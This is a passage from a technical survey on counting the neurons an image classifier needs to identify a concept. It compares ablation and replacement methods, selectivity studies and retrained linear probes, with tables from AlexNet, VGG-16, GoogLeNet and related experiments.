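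Results for more general classifiers are worse. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) studied the smallest number of inputs that determines a given decision with a chosen probability, in circuits with *d* yes-or-no inputs. They proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee coming within a factor of d^(1−α) of this minimum, for any α above zero. Keeping every input comes within a factor of *d*, so the best possible guarantee is hardly better than that.

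*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves a similar result for networks whose neurons set negative totals to zero, as AlexNet's do. Even approximating the size of the smallest sufficient set of inputs to within a factor of about the square root of the number of inputs is NP-hard, including when the inputs left out take a fixed baseline value. The neurons of a layer are the inputs to the rest of the network, so the result applies to a keep-only test on a single picture. These proofs concern worst-case networks, and the problem may be easier for a trained classifier, though this is not guaranteed.

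*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (Sharma and Srivastava, 2020) shows that the removal version of the problem, finding the smallest set of neurons whose loss eliminates a behaviour, is even harder in models of biological circuits. The proof relies on the difficulty of simulating such circuits. An image classifier runs in a single pass, so the result doesn't carry over.

Researchers can check with little computation whether any neuron in the final set is unnecessary. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an algorithm for circuits inside networks that keeps trying to remove components until a complete pass removes none. In the greedy example above, this kind of check would discard A and leave B and C. However, it can stop before finding the smallest possible set. Three neurons that each cover a different third of the cats would pass, even if the layer also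 contained two neurons that each covered a different half.

### Which rules do better in practice

Dhamdhere and colleagues provide the most direct comparison. They ranked the filters of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, by conductance, activation, gradient times activation, and "internal influence", which averages the gradient along the path but leaves out the activation. They then trained a linear classifier on the top filters to distinguish five classes, where guessing would be right 20% of the time. The percentages below are averages over four sets of classes.

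| Accuracy with the top filters | 5 filters | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.5 | 48.5 | 55.8 | 60.5 |
| Internal influence | 48.5 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.9 | 76.0 | 79.7 | 84.4 |
| Conductance | 68.9 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 87.8 |

Conductance meets an 80% threshold with 10 filters. Gradient times activation falls just short with 15 and passes with 20, while the other two rules fail even with 20. With only about 20 test pictures per class, small gaps in the table may be noise, but the gap between conductance and plain activation is far too large to be noise. Plain activation does badly partly because a filter that is active on every picture gets a high score without distinguishing anything.

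Dhamdhere and colleagues also checked how closely each score matched the effect of ablating a single filter. The correlation was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation. They discounted the 0.92 because ablating one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. Conductance selected better sets despite its lower correlation, so the score that best predicts the damage from losing one neuron is not necessarily the best for a keep-only test.

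Most of the recent comparisons come from language models. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight scores by the coverage of the neuron groups they produce. Activation times gradient had the highest coverage, at 9.94%. The gradient alone reached 6.31%, and scores based on activation alone had much lower coverage than either. This broadly fits the pattern in GoogLeNet, though the task is quite different.

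Two good ranking rules can largely agree on the top neurons but disagree further down. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), two rankings of a language model's neurons shared 42 of their top 50 but only 356 of their top 1,024. If image classifiers are similar, a count of 20 should depend less on the choice of rule than a count of several hundred. A bad rule can misrank even the top neurons. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026) reports that in models that handle both images and text, disabling the neurons ranked highest by an entropy-based rule improved performance on two tasks.

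Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption that large weights matter most. They ranked individual weights by size and by the accuracy lost when each was set to zero. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by only about 25%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. But a weight is a much smaller unit than a neuron, and removing a single weight from a large network changes accuracy so little that the accuracy ranking is mostly noise, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. For whole neurons, Zhou and colleagues found that the total size of a neuron's weights predicted how much accuracy fell when it was ablated, both overall and for the worst-hit class.

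### The dispute over class selectivity

Morcos and colleagues found that a neuron's selectivity for a class, such as cats, was a poor guide to its importance. They studied a fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. For each neuron, they computed the selectivity index for its preferred class, then ablated the neuron and measured how much the network's error over all classes grew. On digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and the increase in error was 0.095, which is close to zero. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so the more selective neurons tended to matter less. Morcos and Barrett (2018) concluded in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a summary for a general audience, that "cat neurons" were no more important than neurons with no obvious preference.

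*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) later reported a consistent result in a trained ResNet-50, where ablating the most selective neurons first reduced accuracy less than ablating neurons in random order.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the single ablations but measured accuracy on each class separately. In their AlexNet for classifying places, no neuron in the three convolutional layers they plotted lowered overall accuracy by more than 1% when removed. But in the fifth layer, more than half the neurons lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10%, and one lowered it by 50%. Removing a more selective neuron tended to cause a larger drop on the class it affected most, even though it lowered overall accuracy less. Both can happen because overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so a fall of 50 percentage points on one class lowers it by only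 0.14 points.

The result for individual classes is the relevant one for counting the neurons needed to identify cats. However, the class a neuron is most selective for is often not the class whose accuracy falls most when the neuron is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the most affected class from a neuron's selectivity. It was right for 38% of neurons in networks it had not been trained on, which is far above chance with 365 classes.

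Part of the negative correlation probably came from ranking neurons from different layers together. Amjad and colleagues ranked neurons by mutual information and by a selectivity score based on how far a neuron's activity on one class departs from its usual activity. Over the whole network, ablating the neurons with the least mutual information did more harm than ablating random ones. Within a single layer, ablating the most informative neurons usually did the most harm.

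Early layers contain general-purpose neurons that score low even though everything later depends on them, while deeper layers contain many informative neurons that can replace one another. Ablating neurons by a ranking across layers therefore removes the first layer first. Morcos and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since most of their negative correlation came from early layers and later layers showed no relationship. However, Amjad and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, and their pattern was less clear in those trained with batch normalization, which most modern image classifiers use. The required count avoids this problem because it uses a ranking within one layer.

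How selectivity is measured also matters. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) sorted the neurons in each layer of AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 into 16 groups of equal size by selectivity, measured as the plain difference in mean activation, and by average activation on all pictures. For each group, they trained a linear classifier to recognise a class from that group's neurons alone, then ablated the group and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of answers.

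The linear classifiers did best on the groups that were most selective, whether for the class or against it. Ablation usually hurt classification most when a group was both highly selective and highly active. In AlexNet's third layer, ablating that group lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places on average. The drop for "junco", a small bird, did not exceed 60 places in any layer. MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 also depended on other groups. The selectivity index used by Morcos and colleagues does not account for activation strength, although strongly active neurons usually contribute much more to the class score.

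Hayne and colleagues conclude that some of the neurons linear classifiers pick out are ones the network doesn't use. Their test may be too narrow to show this for neurons that respond to everything except the class. It used only pictures of the class, and these neurons are already nearly inactive on those pictures, so setting them to zero changes little. Removing them might cause the network to misclassify other pictures as the class. A test that measures balanced accuracy would detect such errors, so a ranking for that test should not automatically discard these neurons.

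Leavitt and Morcos instead changed selectivity during training, by adding a term to the quantity that training minimises to penalise or reward a high average selectivity index. In a ResNet18 trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at 0.12, accuracy was no worse than without the added term. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, cutting selectivity about twentyfold lowered accuracy by 2 percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

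These experiments show that a network can learn to classify well without selective neurons. This is consistent with the ablations by Zhou and colleagues, which concern the neurons that an ordinary network relies on. The experiments also suggest that the number of neurons needed to identify a concept depends on training as well as on the concept. A network whose neurons are less selective would probably need more of them to identify cats at the same accuracy, even if the full network recognised cats just as well.

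## Switching neurons off in the trained network

The most direct way to test a top-*k* set is to use the trained network without changing its weights. The network processes a picture up to the chosen layer, where the researcher overwrites the activations of some neurons. The later layers then compute class scores from the altered activations. In a convolutional layer, the researcher overwrites the filter's value at every position of its map.

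Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, instead set every weight and bias leading into a neuron to zero, so that nothing from the picture could pass through it. In networks with batch normalization, a step that shifts and rescales a filter's output by stored amounts, a filter with zero weights can still pass on a nonzero constant unless the researcher also disables the shift. Overwriting the activation itself avoids this problem.

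### Keeping the top neurons or removing them

The keep-only test gives the required count, or K_keep for short. The removal test gives a different number:

K_remove = min { k : s(L without Tₖ) ≤ u }

Here *s* is again the score, and *u* is a low value, at or just above chance. K_remove is the number of top neurons that must be switched off before the network can no longer identify the concept.

If either of two neurons can identify a cat alone, keeping one is enough, so K_keep is 1. The network fails only after losing both, so K_remove is 2. If the network instead outputs "cat" only when both neurons are active, K_keep is 2 and K_remove is 1. Neither count can therefore be inferred from the other. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) reports an example of the first pattern in a language model. A set of neurons was sufficient for recognising machine-written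 text, but ablating it lowered the accuracy of a classifier using all 9,216 neurons by at most 0.11 percentage points, because thousands of other neurons carried similar information.

Bau and colleagues ran both tests on the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, which has 512 neurons. For each of the 365 scene classes, they ranked the neurons by ablating them one at a time on training pictures. They then zeroed whole sets of neurons and measured accuracy on separate pictures, without retraining. The results for "ski resort" were as follows.

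| Neurons available in the layer | "Ski resort" against other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the top 4 | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the top 20 | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The top four neurons respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Feucht and Bau's course notes, *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), put the loss from removing the snow neuron alone at 9–10%.

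The other classes behaved similarly. Removing the 20 most important neurons for each class reduced accuracy on that class to 53.0% on average, just above the chance level of 50%. Keeping only those 20 neurons and zeroing the other 492 lowered accuracy by just 3.6 percentage points on average.

So for a typical class, 20 of the 512 neurons were nearly sufficient, and the network could hardly identify the class without them. The keep-only result is more surprising. Bau and colleagues chose neurons whose individual removal did damage, so removing 20 together was likely to do a lot of damage, but the ranking didn't guarantee that those 20 would work on their own. The experiment doesn't establish that 20 is the smallest sufficient number, since it used the same set size for every class.

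The accuracies over all classes show how specific the sets are. Switching off the 20 ski-resort neurons lowered the network's overall accuracy by 0.7 points, while a network with only those 20 could recognise almost nothing except ski resorts.

The effect of removing a set is not the sum of the effects of removing its members. Meyes and colleagues trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and an accuracy of 94.6%. Removing one of these neurons cost 44.5 percentage points, and removing another cost only 1.4. When they removed neurons in pairs, the damage was greater than the two separate losses added together. Some removals also helped particular classes. One neuron's removal lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.7%. K_remove therefore has to come from removing whole sets. (In the larger VGG-19, retraining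 repaired most of the damage, so a count made after retraining describes a different network.)

### What to put in place of an activation

When researchers ablate a neuron, they must choose what value it passes to the next layer. Zero is the simplest choice. Alternatives include the neuron's mean over a set of reference pictures and its most common value (its "peak"). Researchers can also use its value on another picture, which they call resampling, add random noise to the real activation, or replace the activation only when it falls within a certain range.

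If a neuron's activation has mean μ and variance σ², the average squared change that each method makes is easy to work out.

| Replacement | Value passed on | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | σ² + μ² |
| Mean | μ | σ² |
| Peak | the most common value, p | σ² + (p − μ)² |
| Resampled | the value on another picture, drawn at random | 2σ² |
| Added noise | the activation plus noise of variance v | v |
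| Range | 0 inside the range, the real activation outside it | at most σ² + μ² |

Resampling gives 2σ² because the old and new values both vary, each with variance σ². Among replacements that ignore the picture, the mean always gives the smallest average squared change, but a small change may still be harmful. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one picture in ten and zero on the rest. The average squared change is 10 with zeros, 9 with the mean and 18 with resampling. Yet setting the neuron to zero leaves its activation unchanged on nine pictures in ten, while setting it to its mean of 1 changes its activation on every picture to a value it never normally takes.

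### An example with five neurons

The choice of replacement can change the count even in a very simple network. Suppose a layer has five neurons, and the network chooses between classes A and B with the score

score = a₁ + a₂ + 0.5(a₃ + a₄ + a₅) − 5

The network classifies a picture as A if the score is positive and as B if it is negative. A picture of A has activations (4, 3, 1, 1, 1) and scores +3.5. A picture of B has activations (0, 0, 1, 1, 1) and scores −3.5. With equal numbers of A and B pictures, the mean activations are (2, 1.5, 1, 1, 1). The ranking puts neuron 1 first and neuron 2 second.

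If we keep only neuron 1 and set the others to zero, the picture of A scores 4 − 5 = −1, so the network gets it wrong. Keeping neuron 2 as well raises the score to 4 + 3 − 5 = +2, so the required count is 2. If we instead keep only neuron 1 and set the others to their means, the picture of A scores 4 + 1.5 + 1.5 − 5 = +2 and the picture of B scores −2. The network classifies both correctly, so the required count is 1.

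The removal test gives the opposite pattern. Setting neuron 1 to zero gives the picture of A a score of 3 + 1.5 − 5 = −0.5, so the network misclassifies it. Setting neuron 1 to its mean gives a score of +1.5, and the network still classifies the picture correctly. The network can tell the two pictures apart until neuron 2 is also set to its mean, at which point both score 0. Setting neurons to zero therefore makes neuron 1 appear necessary but not sufficient, while setting them to their means makes it appear sufficient but not necessary.

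The table adds the other replacements that ignore the picture. K_remove is the number of neurons at which accuracy falls to 50%.

| Replacement | Keep only neuron 1: scores of A and B | Remove neuron 1: scores of A and B | K_keep | K_remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −1, −5 | −0.5, −3.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean | +2, −2 | +1.5, −1.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Peak, if B is more common | +0.5, −3.5 | −0.5, −3.5 | 1 | 1 |
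| Resampled from a picture of A | +3.5, −0.5 | +3.5, +0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Resampled from a picture of B | +0.5, −3.5 | −0.5, −3.5 | 1 | 1 |

Neurons 3, 4 and 5 cause the problem with zeros in the keep-only test. They carry no information about the class, but together they always add 1.5 to the score, and the constant of −5 is suited to scores that include this amount. Zeroing them lowers every score by 1.5. The picture of A then scores −1 and the picture of B scores −5, so both fall below the cut-off of 0, but a cut-off of −3 would separate them. A refitted classifier can learn a new cut-off, but the unchanged network still uses 0.

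The mean has its own weakness because it depends on the reference pictures. If only one of them in ten shows A, the means of neurons 1 and 2 fall to 0.4 and 0.3. Removing neuron 1 then leaves the picture of A with a score of 0.4 + 3 + 1.5 − 5 = −0.1, and K_remove drops from 2 to 1. Any report of a count based on means should therefore state the mix of reference pictures. Overlap between the reference and test pictures seems to matter much less. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reports ablations of whole blocks in an image network, with some reference pictures among the test pictures. Scoring again without those pictures changed no effect by more than 0.024 percentage points.

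A filter in a convolutional layer has a value at every position, so these values can be replaced with a single mean or with a separate mean for each position. *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) takes the filter's mean at the centre of the map and uses it at every position. Morcos and colleagues computed a separate mean for each position. Neither replacement contains information about the particular picture. For a neuron that responds to sky, separate means would be high near the top of the map and low near the bottom, which is probably closer to what later layers usually receive.

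### The best possible constant

Li and Janson (2024) argue in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that the importance of a neuron, or any other part of a network, should be the gap between the full network's performance and the best performance possible without that part. They therefore replace the part with the constant that gives the lowest average loss, where loss measures how far the outputs move from the originals. They find this constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

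No replacement that is independent of the picture gives a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so the best constant does at least as well as either. If the replacement is random, as in resampling, its average loss is an average of the losses that each possible value would give as a constant, and an average cannot be lower than the smallest value in it.

If the score is the average loss and the researcher optimises the constants for each set of ablated neurons, any set that passes a keep-only test with zeros, means or resampled values will also pass with the best constants, so K_keep can only fall or stay the same. K_remove can only rise or stay the same, because the network is harder to break. Zeros and means show the same pattern in the five-neuron example. This usually holds when the score is accuracy too, but not always, because a lower loss doesn't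 guarantee more correct answers.

One objection is that optimising constants is a form of training. In a keep-only test with 492 ablated neurons, the researcher would fit 492 numbers to the data, and those numbers could correct errors in the network's cut-offs that are unrelated to the ablated neurons. This would partly refit the classifier, even though the weights would not change.

### Patterns that never occurred in training

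Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which ablation does damage. "Deletion" is the loss of the information that the activation carried about the picture. "Spoofing" is the effect of false information in the value that replaces the activation. It may make the network treat the picture as a different one, or it may conflict with the remaining activations and produce a combination that never occurred in training. A count of the neurons needed to identify a concept should reflect only deletion.

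Spoofing can cause most of the damage that an ablation test measures. Li and Janson ablated parts of GPT-2, a small language model, while it completed sentences with the right person's name. For the median part, the loss from substituting the best constant was 11.1% of the loss from substituting zero, 33.0% of that from the mean and 17.7% of that from resampling. Spoofing therefore caused nearly nine tenths of the damage from zeroing a typical part. These parts were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, so the proportions could be very different for single neurons in an image classifier.

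A small example shows how false information can spread. Suppose a fur neuron and a whisker neuron both have an activation of 1 on cats and 0 on everything else. A neuron in the next layer computes

h = max(0, fur − whiskers − 0.5)

Since fur and whiskers always appear together, *h* is zero on every training picture. Setting the whisker neuron to zero raises *h* to 0.5 on cats. If *h* happens to raise the score for "fox", the network may then classify cats as foxes, and a removal test will exaggerate how much the network relies on the whisker neuron. Replacing the whisker neuron with its mean avoids this if half the reference pictures show cats, because *h* is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If cats are rare, the mean is close to zero, so *h* is again close to 0.5 on cats.

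In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove that such combinations can occur even when each neuron's value is realistic. For example, if two neurons' activations for one class fill a disc of radius *r* when plotted against each other, then combining one neuron's activation from a picture at the right-hand edge with the other's from a picture at the top edge gives a point √(r² + r²) ≈ 1.41*r* from the centre. This point is outside the disc, even though both values are real activations. The paper extends the proof to most other shapes, but not to a box with sides parallel to the axes, because any value of one neuron inside it can occur with any value of the other.

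Leaving the disc is harmless to the class score if the later layers give the same output for the new point as for the old one. Grant and colleagues call a change "pernicious" if it activates normally inactive pathways or alters behaviour the researcher isn't measuring. Normally inactive pathways can also produce the right answer. A researcher using a keep-only test would then credit the kept neurons with identifying the concept, even though the answer came partly from a pathway that plays no role in normal operation.

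Resampling works better if all the ablated neurons take their values from the same picture, so that those values are at least consistent with one another. The MambaVision experiments do this for a whole block, replacing its activation with a real one from a different image. In a keep-only test, though, the kept neurons' values still conflict with the rest. Twenty neurons may have activations typical of a cat while the other 492 have activations typical of a truck. If the network outputs "truck", this doesn't show that the 20 neurons lack the information to identify a cat.

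Researchers can check for side effects by looking at the next layer. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) set one neuron to zero and measure how much each neuron in the following layer changes. They use this to trace which neurons depend on which, so they count only decreases and set increases to zero. Increases are at least as important for detecting spoofing, since *h* rises from 0 to 0.5 in the example above. Results are also harder to interpret when an activation is changed by a larger amount. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that estimates from replaced activations include interactions between parts of the network, and that these interactions grow with the difference between the old and new activations.

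### How the replacements compare in practice

In image classifiers like those in most of the early counting work, zero may be a better replacement value than the mean. Morcos and colleagues ablated growing numbers of filters in convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, and found that setting the filters' activations to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their means. This is probably because these networks set negative totals to zero, so zero is a common activation, as it is in AlexNet's fifth layer. If a neuron is usually silent, its peak is also at or very near zero, so peak ablation is almost the same as zero ablation.

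Language models often show the opposite pattern. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that zero ablation did more damage than mean ablation, so more components had to stay in the model to preserve its performance (a higher K_keep). But the difference may be small for neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) used two ranking methods to score how necessary groups of neurons were to several language models. The average score was 0.49 with both zeros and means under one method, and 0.50 with zeros and 0.45 with means under the other.

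Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, compared zero, mean, resampled and peak ablation. To find a neuron's peak, they sorted its activations into narrow bins and took the middle of the fullest bin. They tested three language models (OPT, Mistral and RoBERTa) and ViT, an image classifier built from transformer layers like those in language models. They ablated randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers, 10% at a time, and repeated this with three random selections. The table gives accuracy in percent with half of these neurons ablated.

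| Replacement | ViT (images) | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 80.3 | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 |
| Peak | 47.7 | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 |
| Mean | 48.7 | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 |
| Zero | 48.7 | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 |
| Resampled | 39.3 | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 |

Peak ablation did slightly less damage than the other methods in the language models at this stage. In the image classifier, zero, mean and peak ablation were statistically indistinguishable, and the damage depended far more on which neurons were randomly selected than on what replaced their activations. Resampling did the most damage in all four models. The ranges for the language models cover three kinds of random text. For ViT, the resampled activations came from images of random pixels, and activations from real photographs might have done less damage.

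Most of the attention neurons in this experiment had activations spread symmetrically around zero, so zero, mean and peak were nearly the same. The three values are not interchangeable in every image classifier. In AlexNet or VGG-16, for example, activations are never negative, and a neuron's mean is above zero unless the neuron is completely silent.

When Pochinkov and colleagues ablated 90% of ViT's neurons at random, its accuracy across all 1,000 classes was at most 0.5%, whatever replaced the neurons' activations. Bau and colleagues zeroed 96% of the neurons in one layer of VGG-16 and lost only a few percentage points of accuracy on the chosen class. Besides using a different network, they ablated only one layer, kept the neurons that mattered most and tested one class at a time.

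### Noise and partial ranges

Adding noise to a neuron is a poor way to remove it because the original activation is still present. A neuron with discriminability *D* = 1 is right 69% of the time on its own. Adding noise with the same variance as the neuron's activation within each class lowers *D* to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 and accuracy to 64%. Even with nine times that variance, accuracy is 56%. Some of the neuron's contribution always remains, so a keep-only count based on noise depends on how much noise the researcher adds. Noise can also push an activation below zero, which is impossible in a layer that sets negative totals to zero. For a different purpose, Morcos and colleagues added noise to all neurons at once, scaled to each neuron's variance. They found that networks that had memorised random labels were more sensitive to the noise than networks trained on real labels.

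Range masking is meant for neurons that respond to several concepts. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, compute a neuron's mean μ and standard deviation σ on examples of one concept, and set the activation to zero only if it lies in the range

[μ − 2.5σ, μ + 2.5σ]

For a normal distribution, this range covers about 98.8% of the concept's examples. Activations outside it stay as they are.

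The experiments used language models. In one, Haider and colleagues ablated half the neurons in the second-to-last layer of a GPT-2 model that sorted articles into 14 categories. Zeroing the neurons completely lowered accuracy on the target category by 81.0 percentage points and on the other categories by 15.4. Range masking lowered accuracy on the target almost as much, by 78.2 points, but on the other categories by only 1.5. It was much less selective in a Llama model, where it still lowered accuracy on the other categories by 66.3 points, compared with 91.2 for complete zeroing.

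Image classifiers whose neurons cannot have negative activations are a harder case for range masking. If a neuron's activations on cats have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the range runs from −2 to 3. This range includes zero and probably most of the neuron's activations on other pictures, so masking it has much the same effect as zeroing the whole neuron.

A more basic problem is that range masking can leave all the information in place. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 8 and 12 on cats and between 2 and 4 on dogs. After masking, it is zero on cats and still 2 to 4 on dogs, so it separates them as well as before, but in reverse order. The network will make mistakes because its weights are unchanged and a high activation still raises the score for cats. In Li and Janson's terms, this is spoofing without any deletion. Range masking is useful for stopping a network from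 recognising one concept while sparing others, but a removal count based on it does not measure how many neurons carry information about that concept.

### Ablating several layers at once

All the counts so far come from ablating neurons in a single layer. The earlier layers are intact, so the kept neurons have their normal activations. If the researcher also ablates neurons in earlier layers, the kept neurons receive incomplete input and their activations change. A keep-only test across several layers is therefore stricter.

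*NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) ran tests of this kind on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. Its method starts at the output neuron for a class and finds the 50 image patches that activate it most. It then scores the neurons in the layer below with integrated gradients, which is closely related to conductance. The highest-scoring neurons, usually 16, become the output neuron's "core concept neurons". The method then finds the core neurons of each of these one layer further down, and so on.

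For 50 randomly chosen ImageNet classes, Cao and colleagues either kept only the core neurons or ablated only those neurons, first in one layer at a time and then in every layer from the output down to a chosen depth. Keeping the core neurons preserved accuracy much better than keeping equally many random neurons, and ablating them reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones. The largest gap was in GoogLeNet's layer 5a, the second-to-last block before the output. Ablating the core neurons there reduced accuracy almost to zero, while ablating random neurons made very little difference.

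They also varied the number of core neurons per target. With 4 or 8, the keep-only results were unstable and accuracy fell further. With 20 or 24, tested on ten classes, the loss of accuracy was negligible, and 24 was hardly better than 20. In another test, they started from 16 and added 50% more neurons in each layer. This hardly helped ResNet50. It improved GoogLeNet's accuracy by 25%, but only in layer 5b, directly below the output.

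The limit of 16 core neurons applies to each target neuron, so these numbers don't show how many neurons a whole layer needs. Layer 5b, directly below the output, has one target and therefore at most 16 core neurons. Layer 5a, the next one down, has up to 16 targets with up to 16 core neurons each, or 256 in all if none overlap. Its near-total loss of accuracy may therefore have come from switching off far more than 16 neurons. Only in 5b does the limit apply to the whole layer, which probably explains why extra neurons helped only there. If so, GoogLeNet needed somewhat more than 16 neurons in that layer for a typical class. That is close to the 20 that were nearly enough in VGG-16, although the two experiments used different rankings, scores and classes.

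## Retraining the classifier on the kept neurons

The result of an ablation test depends on both what the kept neurons respond to and how ablating the others affects the later layers. Researchers who want to study only the neurons can discard the later layers and train a new classifier on the activations of the top *k* neurons, keeping the network's weights fixed. They don't need to choose a replacement value for the other neurons' activations, because those aren't inputs to the new classifier.

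The score of a refitted classifier measures how well a weighted sum of the kept activations can identify the concept, not whether the network uses those neurons for that purpose. Suppose a neuron is active on every cat and on nothing else, but all the weights leading out of it are zero. A refitted classifier on that neuron alone would always be right, so the required count would be 1, although ablating the neuron would not change the network's output.

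### Why the count is usually lower

In the last hidden layer, the network's own cat score is a weighted sum of activations. If a researcher keeps only the set *T*ₖ and holds every other neuron at a constant cᵢ, such as zero or its mean, the score becomes

s(x) = [b + Σ wᵢcᵢ over the ablated neurons] + Σ wᵢaᵢ(x) over the kept neurons

The part in brackets is the same for every picture, so the ablated network's cat score is a linear classifier on the kept neurons. The best linear classifier on those neurons must do at least as well. Therefore K_refit, the number of neurons required with the best refitted classifier, cannot be higher than K_keep when both are measured on telling cats from other pictures, with the same ranking, score and threshold.

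Retraining helps partly because it sets a new cut-off. In the earlier five-neuron example, the keep-only test needed two neurons when the others were set to zero. A retrained classifier needs only neuron 1, with a cut-off of 2, because that neuron's activation is 4 on class A and 0 on class B.

New weights can help too. Let *c* be 1 on cats and 0 on other pictures, and let *n* be the brightness of the picture, which is equally often 0, 1, 2 or 3 in both groups. Neurons 1 and 2 are copies with activation *c* + *n*, and neuron 3 has activation *n*. The network computes

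score = a₁ + a₂ − 2a₃ = 2c

and identifies every cat. Ranking by the size of the weights puts neuron 3 first and neuron 1 second. If we keep those two and hold neuron 2 at a constant, the score is *c* − *n* plus that constant. The network now subtracts the brightness twice although only one of the copies still adds it. Its balanced accuracy is at most 62.5%, whatever the cut-off. A refitted classifier can use a₁ − a₃ = *c* instead and is always right. K_refit is 2, while K_keep is 3.

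The guarantee covers only the last hidden layer. When the kept neurons are in an earlier layer, the layers after it can compute things that a weighted sum cannot, such as whether exactly one of two neurons is active, so a keep-only test can succeed where a refitted linear classifier fails. A refitted classifier may also do badly because it had too few training pictures. If the threshold is a share of full performance, the two tests will usually have different thresholds, because a new classifier trained on the whole layer rarely scores exactly the same as the original network.

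### Counts for twenty classes in AlexNet

In 2014, Agrawal and colleagues set the pattern for later work. They trained a linear support vector machine for each of the 20 PASCAL classes. This type of classifier places its boundary to leave the widest margin between two groups. Its inputs were the maximum activations of all 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth layer. They then ranked the filters by the size of their weights, ignoring the sign, so a filter that was strong evidence against a class could rank as high as one that was strong evidence for it.

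Agrawal and colleagues then trained a new support vector machine on each of 17 nested sets of top-ranked filters, from the top filter alone to all 256. They ranked the filters only once, without checking what each one added to those already chosen, although they call the strategy greedy. Filters that duplicate higher-ranked ones could therefore inflate the counts.

They measured performance by average precision and recorded how many neurons were needed to reach 50% and 90% of full performance. They did this before and after further training on PASCAL, and repeated it for the 4,096 neurons of the last hidden layer. Each entry below gives the count before and after that training.

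| Class | Fifth layer, 50% | Fifth layer, 90% | Last hidden layer, 50% | Last hidden layer, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1 → 1 | 15 → 10 | 1 → 1 | 17 → 2 |
| Cat | 2 → 2 | 20 → 20 | 1 → 1 | 31 → 8 |
| TV monitor | 2 → 2 | 25 → 20 | 1 → 1 | 8 → 4 |
| Car | 3 → 2 | 30 → 25 | 1 → 1 | 32 → 2 |
| Dog | 2 → 3 | 30 → 35 | 2 → 1 | 35 → 18 |
| Bicycle | 3 → 1 | 35 → 30 | 1 → 1 | 40 → 7 |
| Bottle | 10 → 5 | 35 → 30 | 2 → 1 | 17 → 5 |
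| Chair | 5 → 3 | 35 → 35 | 2 → 1 | 40 → 19 |
| Aeroplane | 15 → 10 | 40 → 35 | 1 → 1 | 33 → 6 |
| Bus | 10 → 5 | 40 → 35 | 3 → 1 | 32 → 10 |
| Motorbike | 3 → 10 | 40 → 40 | 2 → 1 | 37 → 16 |
| Horse | 10 → 15 | 45 → 30 | 2 → 1 | 37 → 9 |
| Potted plant | 10 → 5 | 45 → 35 | 3 → 1 | 29 → 7 |
| Train | 10 → 5 | 45 → 40 | 2 → 1 | 17 → 3 |
| Sheep | 20 → 15 | 50 → 40 | 3 → 1 | 40 → 7 |
| Bird | 15 → 20 | 80 → 80 | 1 → 1 | 40 → 11 |
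| Boat | 15 → 15 | 80 → 80 | 2 → 1 | 40 → 4 |
| Dining table | 15 → 15 | 80 → 80 | 11 → 1 | 40 → 32 |
| Cow | 15 → 10 | 100 → 50 | 6 → 2 | 40 → 27 |
| Sofa | 25 → 15 | 100 → 80 | 5 → 3 | 40 → 40 |

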